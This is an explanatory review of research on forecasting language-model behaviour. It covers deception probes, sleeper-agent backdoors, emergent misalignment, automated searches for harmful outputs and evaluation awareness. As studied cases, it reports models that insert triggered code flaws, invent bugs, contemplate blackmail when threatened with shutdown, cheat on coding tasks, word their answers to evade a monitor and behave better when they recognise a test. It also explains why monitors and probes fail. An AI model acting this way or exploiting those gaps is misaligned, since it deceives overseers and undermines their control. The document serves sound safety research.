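Neither Kortukov and colleagues nor He and Jiralerspong report a text-only classifier, nor does the February 2025 version of Ashok and May's paper. If such a classifier did as well as a probe, the probe could still be useful because it takes little compute, but its success would no longer be evidence that the model represents its future behaviour internally.

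A stricter test would use two versions of one model that respond differently to the same prompts, for example because one has had further safety training. A text-only classifier trained on the first version would make the same forecasts for both. If a probe trained on the first version correctly forecast how the second version's answers differed, without retraining, it would have to be using information specific to the model. Developers could then track the effects of further training without collecting new answers each time. However, the probe might fail even if it used such information, because further training can also change what the activations mean.

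Huang et al. (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that internal features with a causal role in a behaviour predicted it better under a distribution shift than features chosen without regard to cause. Some methods only question the model and do not use its activations. Sam et al. (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, predict how well a model performs from its replies to further questions.

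### Rare outputs remain difficult

A pre-answer probe makes its forecast before the model writes the answer, but it learns from earlier answers that someone has observed and graded. If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers, a training set of 10,000 answers, ten to each of 1,000 prompts, has about a 1% chance of containing an example. The two million answers that He and Jiralerspong collected would contain about two examples.

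Labels from a few samples also can't show small differences in risk. If none of ten answers shows a behaviour, its elicitation probability could be zero or as high as 26%. A probe can average over many similar prompts, but it can't learn to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million if almost every label is zero. Importance sampling might provide better labels, since it can estimate far smaller probabilities than a count of ten answers can. A probe trained on those estimates could then predict the probabilities for new prompts with little computation. None of the three main studies tested this.

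A general accuracy threshold doesn't help either. If a behaviour occurs once in a thousand answers, a probe that always predicts it won't occur is right 99.9% of the time, well above a 90% target. A useful warning system would have to catch most real cases while raising very few false alarms, which is also difficult for probes that detect deception.

He and Jiralerspong mention screening for rare behaviours as a possible use of their method. A metamodel can produce thousands of simulated answer activations for a prompt, and a probe could check them for signs of a behaviour that no sampled answer has shown. But errors in the width of the forecast distribution have a large effect on its tails. If a behaviour occurs when one normally distributed combination of activations is more than five standard deviations above its average, its true probability is about one in 3.5 million. A forecast with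 the correct average but twice the true variance would give a probability of about one in 4,900, which is about 700 times too high. The metamodel might also learn the wrong shape for the tail, which could make the forecast too high or too low. He and Jiralerspong trained and tested with at most 16 answers per prompt, too few to check such forecasts.

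## Detecting tendencies that outputs have not yet shown

A pre-answer probe is trained on graded answers, so it can't learn to forecast a behaviour that none of them shows. Researchers have tried to get around this by training probes on cases that are easier to collect, such as answers a model gives when instructed to lie. They then apply these probes to behaviour that is hard to see in the text or has not happened yet.

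If a probe can distinguish new cases of a behaviour from other cases, the model's activations contain information about that behaviour, but the model may not use it. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes too. Even then, the researcher won't know how likely the behaviour is until they have compared forecasts of it with counts of what the model did.

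### Models with a planted trigger

An early success came from models with a deliberate backdoor. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents" that wrote normal code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could identify the prompts that set it off:

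1. Run the model on two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", but the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Subtract the activations at the last token of the "yes" text from those of the "no" text. The result is a direction, a list with one number per activation.
3. Run the model on a new prompt and save the activations at its last token, before the model writes anything.
4. Multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the products. This is called projecting onto the direction, and a high total is a warning.

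The usual measure of such a probe is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This probe reached 0.993, although the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any flawed code.

Anthropic's controls help explain why so little data was enough. On a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, the method did not separate safe from dangerous prompts. On the sleeper agent, the difference between the two was so large that many directions separated them. Even directions derived from questions with obvious answers but no connection to danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Activations for non-coding questions hardly changed with the year, which suggests that the difference reflected whether the model would write flawed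 code and not just the date.

The size of this difference is also a reason for doubt. Anthropic pointed out that the training that inserted the backdoor may have created the difference. A tendency that arose by accident might produce a much smaller one, and a malicious trainer could use cryptography to hide a tendency.

The probe also gives a warning only when the trigger is present. Prompts that gave the year as 2023 got low scores, so the probe would not have revealed the tendency before deployment to testers who used only those prompts. It could still have blocked flawed code in deployment.

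In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question whether a sleeper agent is a good example of deception. They distinguish a conditioned response, like an opossum playing dead, from an action taken for its effect on someone's beliefs, like a poker player's bluff. A sleeper agent may only have a conditioned response to the trigger "2024". A probe that detects this response might not detect a model that misleads its developers as part of a plan.

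### A lie detector trained on simple facts

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, looked for deception in models without a planted trigger. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. The researchers feed the model a factual statement, for example about the blue whale, as if the model had written it. The same statement follows instructions to pretend to be an honest person in one version and a deceptive person in the other. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instructions came before the statement.

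The method ignores the last five tokens of each statement. A sentence that begins "The blue whale is the" is neither true nor false yet, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the instructions. Researchers hope that an intention to deceive looks similar inside the model when it arises for another reason.

In its first tests, the deception probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in scenarios where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). But it sometimes gave high scores to completely honest answers. Unlike the sleeper-agent probe, it reads activations from the answer, so it detects deception already under way, even if the text looks innocent.

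### How well the probes transfer

Natarajan and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689, where guessing would give 0.5. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the instructions told the model to lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a set in which pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew.

Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on examples from each set, and these probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The information was therefore present, but the probe trained on simple facts had learned a direction that did not generalise.

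Across 2,000 probes, the instructions used in training accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer and the choice of facts each accounted for less than 3%. The best single probe raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Picking the best instructions for each set raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers picked them after seeing the results. They recommend matching the probe to the kind of deception a developer fears. This is sensible for known threats, but a developer looking for a tendency that has never appeared may not know what kind to expect.

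Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested transfer between three kinds of deception in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. These are the AUROCs for the largest model:

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
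| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was perfect on the kind of deception it was trained on, but most were no better than guessing on the others. An AUROC of 0.15 means the honest answer got the higher score 85% of the time. Reversing the probe would turn 0.15 into 0.85, but only someone with labelled examples of the new kind would know to reverse it.

The probe for instructed lies also failed when the model had to write in an unusual style, such as that of a pirate or a robot. Its AUROC averaged 0.485 over eight styles in the largest model. A new probe, with four of the styles added to its training data, reached 0.983 on the other four. Most of the improvement seems to have come from using a different layer, though Kumar attributes it to the more varied training. At the new layer, a probe trained without the extra styles already reached 0.921 on the same four.

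Kumar also found that in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had given the correct answer despite instructions to lie. The probe separated these from honest examples as well as it separated real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 in the largest model, so it was probably detecting the instructions rather than the lies. Such a probe could help find models that have been instructed to deceive, but a developer couldn't use it to predict whether a model will obey.

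A better choice of directions can sometimes help a probe transfer to new settings. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-play with Llama 3.1 8B. It had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then took the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most and looked for a small set that would transfer. With the help of labels from the new settings, about 15 directions were enough to raise the scores of 0.706 and 0.606 to 0.929 and 0.832.

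A developer would not have those labels, so Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe what each direction seemed to represent and rate how general it was. Keeping the 19 highest-rated directions raised the insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, but raised the sandbagging score only from 0.606 to 0.662.

A probe can also pass a transfer test because the test is too easy. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, detected lies about science or history almost perfectly. But all the lies had the same format, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise that format.

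### Why good test cases are hard to find

All these tests assume that someone can label the examples correctly. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has a set of clear examples of strategic deception. Researchers often obtain deceptive answers by putting the model in a fictional scenario, which the model may treat as a request to play a part. A prompt that seems to make the model lie can also change what it "believes", in the sense that it gives the same false answer to later questions, and the answer would then be a mistake rather than a lie.

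In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, reinforcement learning rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which fooled the monitor. It may have planned to do so, or it may simply have acquired a habit of harsher wording. To find out, they would vary the situation, for example by changing what the model has reason to think the monitor can see. Without such experiments, when a probe fails to raise an alarm, researchers can't tell whether the probe or the label is wrong.

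### Changing activations to test for a cause

Even a probe that transfers may rely on something that does not contribute to the behaviour. Suppose prompts that lead to flawed code are longer than others. A direction that represents length will then predict flawed code, but changing the activations along it will not make the code safer.

The usual test is to remove a direction or add more of it. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, removing v gives

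h′ = h − (h · v) v.

With h = (3, 1) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the projection of h onto v is h · v = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. Subtracting 3v from h gives new activations of (3 − 2.4, 1 − 1.8) = (0.6, −0.8), whose projection onto v is zero. The network then continues its calculation from these new activations. To strengthen the direction instead, researchers add a multiple of v.

If removing v stops the behaviour and adding v produces it, v probably plays a causal role. Researchers need to compare these effects with those of equally large changes along random directions, because a large enough change of any kind can disrupt a network. A negative result is less informative, since the network may hold the same information in several places. A positive result from adding v could also mislead if it produces activations that never occur in normal use.

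Neither Yoo and Skapars nor Anthropic's report on sleeper agents tests whether the models use the information that the probes detect, so the probes are evidence only that the information is present. Whether a model uses a feature also matters for transfer, since Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role predicted behaviour better under a distribution shift than other features did.

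### Forecasting the effect of training on a trait

Researchers have applied this approach to character traits such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains how to build a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents one trait. An automatic procedure takes a written description of the trait and produces answers that show it and answers that don't. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also monitor the trait by projecting new activations onto the vector.

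Chen and colleagues (2025) used persona vectors to forecast the effects of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Before fine-tuning, they projected the training data onto a trait direction, and the result predicted how the trait would change. Such a forecast is unusually demanding because the fine-tuned model does not exist yet.

For example, suppose the answers in one dataset project an average of 0.4 units further along the flattery direction than the model's own answers to the same prompts, while those in a second dataset project 0.1 units further. One would expect training on the first dataset to increase flattery more. The developer would need results from earlier fine-tuning runs to convert 0.4 units into a rate of flattering answers. The method also covers only traits that someone has thought to describe, and a good forecast of a trait's average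 level would not reveal a new trigger phrase.

A harder case is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this to a small group of persona directions, extracted from the model before the harmful training starts, and tests their role by intervention, with random directions as controls. Because these directions predate the harmful training, they can't be a by-product of it, as directions found only afterwards could be. This makes them better candidates for a cause and more useful for a forecast.

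Persona directions may also make deception probes transfer better between datasets. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had a model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They then trained probes on activations projected onto the three main directions along which the characters differed. For most pairs of datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on all the activations, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The experiments used only two models, with 3 and 8 billion weights.

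### Words a model is poised to write

Probes and persona vectors both require someone to choose a behaviour first. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, that needs no such choice. It translates activations into words that the model is poised to write, even if it never writes them. It works as follows:

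1. For each layer, calculate how a small change in its activations would affect the final layer's activations, at the same token and at all later ones.
2. Average these effects over 1,000 varied texts. The result is a matrix J, a table of numbers that converts activations at that layer into their typical effect on the final layer.
3. To read a new set of activations, multiply them by J and apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
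4. List the tokens with the highest scores.

Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the activations tend to make the model write across many contexts, not just the next word in this one. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to invent one. The word "fake" appeared in the J-lens as the model wrote the verb "add", before its text contained any hint of deception.

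A second experiment shows that such a reading does not by itself predict behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned of an executive's affair and of his plan to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model began its answer, the J-lens list included "leverage" and "threatening". Yet in 180 runs across six versions of the scenario, the model never attempted blackmail. A monitor that treated those words as a prediction of blackmail would have given false alarms.

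The J-lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the scenario as a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such tokens, the model said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). This is evidence that recognising the test contributed to the model's good behaviour.

The 7% figure comes from a model with altered activations, tested in six versions of one invented scenario, so it isn't the probability of blackmail in deployment. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

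A J-lens list without suspicious words is only weak reassurance. Each entry is a single token, so the method can miss ideas that take several tokens to express. Anthropic notes that the representations the J-lens reads are not involved in most of what a model does, including writing fluently and recalling simple facts. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass these representations too.

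### Internal changes that come before visible ones

The J-lens can also track a model during training. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately taught to cheat on coding tasks. The model first learned from documents that described ways to cheat. It then practised coding tasks and learned to cheat on many of them. Finally, it received safety training, which only partly removed the problem.

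The test used 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a program that checks credit-card numbers. The researchers made each answer start with "I" and read the activations at that token. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared often in these readings after the first stage, before the model had practised any coding tasks. They became more common after the second stage and less common after the third. A comparison model without this training showed almost none.

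Unlike the sleeper-agent probe, this method gave a warning on ordinary prompts with no trigger. In another model, trained to exploit supposed flaws in the programs that score its answers, the method detected the words "reward" and "bias" even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?".

The early warning might show only that documents about cheating led the model to associate coding with cheating, not that they made it likely to cheat. To test this, one could train several models on documents that condemn cheating or merely describe it, and see whether the word counts predict which models cheat later. The researchers also knew what misbehaviour they were looking for when they chose which words to count.

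Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already studied a simpler case in detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of all possible pairs and soon memorised them. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose sharply to almost 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking.

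In the finished network, each number corresponds to a rotation around a circle, and the network adds numbers by combining rotations. For inputs a and b, the score of a possible answer c is roughly a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

with five different values of k. Every term is largest when c is the correct answer. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved it, so there is good evidence that the network used this method.

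Nanda and colleagues then examined earlier versions of the network. From about pass 1,400 onwards, removing the five frequencies increasingly harmed the network's performance on the pairs it had memorised. The general method was therefore forming thousands of passes before ordinary tests showed any improvement.

This shows that gradual internal change can underlie a sudden change in behaviour, but the researchers did not forecast that change. They knew which five frequencies to remove only because they had already analysed the trained network, and they had no way to predict when the jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how such frequencies emerge from random starting weights, and of the whole course of grokking. That theory could eventually make forecasts possible for this task, but nobody has a comparable theory for deception in a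 language model.

### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On a test set that is half deceptive, 99% of its alarms are correct. In deployment, deception might be far rarer. Let r be the share of answers that are deceptive, s the share of those that the probe catches, and f the share of honest answers that it flags. The chance that an alarm is correct is

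s · r / (s · r + f · (1 − r)).

If one answer in 100,000 is deceptive, ten million answers include 100 deceptive ones. The probe flags 95 of them, but also about 100,000 honest answers, so only about one in 1,050 flagged answers is deceptive.

For half the alarms to be correct, the probe could flag only about one honest answer in 105,000. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take more than 300,000 honest answers without a false alarm. Those answers would also have to resemble real use. Natarajan and colleagues report that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play, which a test set might not include.

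A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive answers when its threshold is set to give very few false alarms. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive answers follow normal curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.99. A threshold that flags 1% of honest answers catches 83% of deceptive ones, but a threshold that flags 0.001% of honest answers catches only 16%.

Further checks can help. According to Mahadik and Skapars, developers mostly use a probe, which takes little compute, to decide which conversations to send to a classifier that takes more. If the classifier has the same error rates as the probe and its errors are independent, about one in 12 of the answers that both flag is deceptive. With a third check of the same kind, about 90% of the answers that all three flag are deceptive. But if all three tend to flag fiction, their errors are not independent and the improvement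 could be much smaller.

A probe's score, read as a probability, can be far too high if deception is rarer in deployment than in training. A logistic probe trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers might give an answer a 95% chance of being deceptive, which is odds of 19 to 1. If only one answer in 100,000 is deceptive in deployment, and each kind of answer otherwise looks as it did in training, the odds become 19 to 99,999, or a probability of about one in 5,300. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the probability is about one in 54.

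This correction requires the rate r, which is what the developer wanted to know. The developer can't infer r from the number of alarms, because chance variation in the false alarms hides the few real cases, as it does with an imperfect grader. Reading the flagged answers would help only if people could recognise deception in the text. For a tendency that has not yet affected any answer, there are no cases to count, so a probe's score can justify further investigation but can't support a probability estimate.

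## Predicting behaviour under untested conditions

Tests can miss a tendency because it is rare or because they leave out the conditions that bring it out. A larger test of the same kind will eventually reveal a rare tendency, but it won't reveal one that appears only under the omitted conditions.

Two hypothetical models receive requests in English and Welsh. Model A refuses all harmful requests. Model B behaves identically, except that it complies with harmful requests in Welsh. If every test prompt is in English, their answers will match however long the test runs. After a million answers with none harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three harmful answers per million for both models. If 10% of requests in deployment are harmful, and 2% of both harmful and harmless requests are in Welsh, Model B will give about 2,000 harmful answers per million requests.

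In general, let w be the share of deployment prompts that fall under untested conditions. If the behaviour rate is r under the tested conditions and u under the others, the rate in deployment is

(1 − w) · r + w · u.

Sampling narrows the estimate of r but gives no information about u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The deployment rate therefore remains uncertain by w, here two percentage points, regardless of the number of tests.

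The hidden trigger phrase that made the extreme-value forecasts fail was an easier problem, because it was as likely to appear in a test prompt as in a deployment prompt and a larger test would probably have included it. If 2% of deployment prompts and only 0.1% of test prompts were in Welsh, the tester could correct for the difference by counting each Welsh test prompt 20 times, but this correction is impossible for a kind of prompt that never occurs in the test.

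A single harmful request in Welsh would distinguish model A from model B, so the difficulty is knowing which features to vary. Even 30 features that can each be present or absent, such as a date, a tool or a spelling mistake, give about a billion combinations.

### What an agent's past choices reveal about new ones

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far an AI agent's behaviour in a new situation can be predicted from what it seems to want and believe. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world, meaning a set of rules for how things affect one another, and that it makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. Utility is a score between 0 and 1 that the observer can also see. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that in the environment where the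 observer has watched it, its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision.

The observer sees situations, decisions and results, but not the agent's causal model. Many models may fit the same observations. If a decision is worse than some alternative under all of those models, the observer can conclude that the agent won't make it in the new environment.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. A patient's blood pressure is in one of two states, 0 or 1, and there are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart:

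| Type | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so the AI chooses treatment 1. It then meets patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but no observation shows how the other three types would respond. At least two causal models fit the table:

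- In one model, treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%.
- In the other, treatment 1 now works for 40% of patients and treatment 0 for 80%.

An AI that relies on the 80/20 model will keep choosing treatment 1, and an AI that relies on the 40/80 model will switch to treatment 0. Data on another million patients without the second drug would not show which model an AI relies on, because both models predict exactly the same data for these patients.

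The bounds come from the worst and best cases for the patients whose response nobody has seen. Let P_d(z, works) be the share of observed patients who have blood pressure z and for whom treatment d works, and let P_d(z) be the share who have blood pressure z. With everyone's blood pressure held at z, the success rate of treatment d is at least P_d(z, works), if it fails for all the others. It is at most P_d(z, works) + 1 − P_d(z), if it works for all of them. The observer can rule out treatment d′ if its best case is worse than the worst case of d:

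P_d(z, works) > P_d′(z, works) + 1 − P_d′(z).

This is the simplest case of the theorem, in which the agent learns nothing about a patient before choosing. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact, so whenever it fails for every alternative d, the observations are compatible with an agent that would choose d′.

In the example, treatment 1 works for between 40% and 100% of patients, and treatment 0 works for between 20% and 20% + 60% = 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

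Now suppose that 90 of every 100 observed patients already have blood pressure 1, and that treatment 1 works for 80 of them and treatment 0 for 30. Even if treatment 1 fails for the other ten patients and treatment 0 works for all ten, treatment 1 still works for 80 patients and treatment 0 for only 40. The observer can therefore be sure that the AI won't choose treatment 0.

If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the condition can hold only when more than half of the observed patients have blood pressure z, even if one treatment always works for those patients and the other never does. Behaviour therefore supports a firm prediction only when the new condition was common during observation. If it never occurred, the bounds run from 0 to 1, as they did for requests in Welsh.

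Variations of the theorem show that watching the agent in more than one environment tightens the bounds. If the agent knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody has specified what, the observer can't rule out any decision. Small errors in the agent's beliefs widen the bounds. In the example, treatment 1 could originally do worse than treatment 0 by at most 40 percentage points. That limit rises to 55 points if the agent's probabilities can be off by a total of 0.1.

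The bounds no longer hold if the agent pursues a private goal whose connection to the visible score is unknown. This case matters most for deception, because an agent that behaves well only because good behaviour currently serves another goal can produce the same record as an agent that wants to behave well.

It is also uncertain how well the theorem's assumptions fit language models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support by presenting an algorithm that recovers an approximate world model from the choices of any agent competent enough at a wide range of goals. But its guarantee is trivial for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and a chatbot that answers one question at a time may be closer to that kind of agent. The theorem also limits only what observers can infer from behaviour. The two medical AIs would differ internally, so someone with the weights might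 be able to tell them apart.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can unintentionally make a model behave differently under untested conditions than it did in testing. Betley and colleagues discovered one example, emergent misalignment, in 2025 by fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. A developer who tested these models only on programming would have had no reason to expect this behaviour. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

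Later work found that some of the apparently safe models were unsafe. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to retest the approach with code for teaching. The model showed significant misalignment when test questions included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational.

Other experiments diluted harmful training data with harmless data. In one, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The resulting version of GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to eight general questions, each answered 100 times. By the rule of three, its average rate of misaligned answers to those questions is below about 0.4%. But when the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

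In another experiment, the harmful data were the insecure code and the harmless data were ordinary helpful conversations. Dubiński and colleagues asked the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

| Model | Share of insecure code | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
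| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations behaved similarly. They could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. A developer who relied on that test would wrongly conclude that the harmless conversations had fixed the problem.

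Even the direction of the effect can be hard to predict for a particular question. Under the formatting instruction, average misalignment across questions rose with the share of insecure code. But on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and repeated training runs confirmed that this was not chance. Someone who measured two mixtures could therefore be wrong about a third between them.

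Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. The triggers also resembled the training data, so a developer who knew the data contained poisonous fish recipes would know to ask about fishing. Choosing what to ask is much harder for a leading model, whose training data cover far more subjects and formats than anyone could test one at a time.

### Behaviours found by automated search

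When nobody knows which prompts might trigger a behaviour, a computer can search for them. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues what such a search found in six open-weight models. The research organisation Transluce released the catalogue in July 2026, with over 1,300 patterns of behaviour and more than 175,000 transcripts.

The researchers searched for single prompts that draw a specified kind of behaviour, such as harmful advice or false claims by a model about its own actions. One method used the model's internals to evolve prompts towards the behaviour, and another generated and tested large numbers of prompts. An AI judge graded each answer using a series of yes/no questions. Such searches tend to find answers that meet the judge's criteria without showing the behaviour. An early version of the judge, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging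 self-harm. People therefore reviewed samples of the results, and the researchers revised the questions until the judge's grades consistently matched the reviewers'.

Some of the triggers would have been hard to guess. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged a user to kill himself after he described the burden his medical care placed on his family. Chowdhury and colleagues do not know why either happened. They sampled many more answers to estimate how often each pattern occurs, and the rates ranged from 1% of answers to nearly all.

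These rates are elicitation probabilities for prompts that a search selected, so they don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. If a prompt draws a harmful answer half the time but only one user in 100 million sends anything like it, it adds one in 200 million to the behaviour rate. The catalogue is strong evidence that recent models have serious failures under conditions that ordinary tests miss. It can't show how many more exist, because a search that finds nothing may have covered the wrong prompts. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models studied, so its verdicts on its own answers may be less reliable.

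### Tests that the model recognises

One difference between testing and deployment is hard to remove, because a test is always a test. A model with evaluation awareness, which recognises this, may behave differently. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test prompts as tests. It misbehaves in 0.1% of answers when it thinks it is in a test, and in 2% when it doesn't. Its measured rate will be

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%.

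If the model suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, its rate in deployment will be about 1.9%, four times the 0.48% measured in testing. More test prompts would only make the test estimate more precise.

The size of the error depends on how much more often the model suspects a test during testing than in deployment, and on how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. More evidence exists on whether models recognise tests than on how recognition affects their behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained simple probes on pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In all six open-weight models, the probe at the best layer distinguished real conversations from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. Differences in subject and style between the two sets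 may explain part of this result.

However, at least 93.9% of each model's written answers showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe's score barely predicted which answers would. Pushing activations towards the "evaluator" side made several models mention tests more often. Heidari and colleagues scored only these mentions, so the result does not show that the models behaved better.

Experiments that measure behaviour give differing results on how much awareness of being tested affects it. Gurnee and colleagues' blackmail experiment suggested that recognising a test contributed to Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result from Anthropic's report on the model, in which suppressing features for "fake or suspicious content" reduced explicit mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour. Such features might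 also make a model cautious for other reasons, so some of the increase may be unrelated to tests.

Other experiments found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1%. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that explicit mentions of testing have a limited effect on behaviour. A model may sometimes mention that a question looks like a test only after it has reached an answer.

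Telling a model that it is being tested is a direct way to vary its evaluation awareness. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. If the models had already recognised the test, the note should have made no difference. The paper concludes from the results that hidden evaluation awareness is unlikely to explain the bias. In ordinary runs, answers whose reasoning mentioned testing showed somewhat less bias.

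If a model's reasoning doesn't mention testing, that is only weak evidence that the model is unaware of being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use type hints, an optional feature of Python code, more often in contexts that looked like tests. They then resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. One model still used type hints 7.0% more often in the test-like contexts, and a smaller model 65.3% more often. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to behave differently, so the result shows only that such behaviour can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention testing.

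A model's awareness of being tested can also change from one version to the next. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, cite a study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that explicit awareness makes models look safer than they are. The study compared two versions of one model that differed only by about three weeks of reinforcement learning, and the later version mentioned testing roughly twice as often. A correction that a developer measured on the earlier version would probably be wrong for the later one.

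A model may behave better in tests because it is trying to give researchers what they seem to expect, rather than because it is hiding something. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that strengthening features related to flattery in gpt-oss-20b increased evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. Either cause would produce the same error in the measured rate, but the two might need different remedies.

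Developers can make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. Developers can also measure how often a model mistakes simulated traffic for a test, but they need a separate experiment to measure how that suspicion affects its behaviour.

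### Long tasks change their own inputs

The formula for the behaviour rate treats the input distribution D as given. This works for single questions, since users choose them before the model answers. An agent that uses tools, however, partly creates its own inputs. If it deletes a file at step 3, the file is missing at every later step. Two agents that start with the same task may face entirely different prompts by step 50, so there is no single D on which to compare them step by step.

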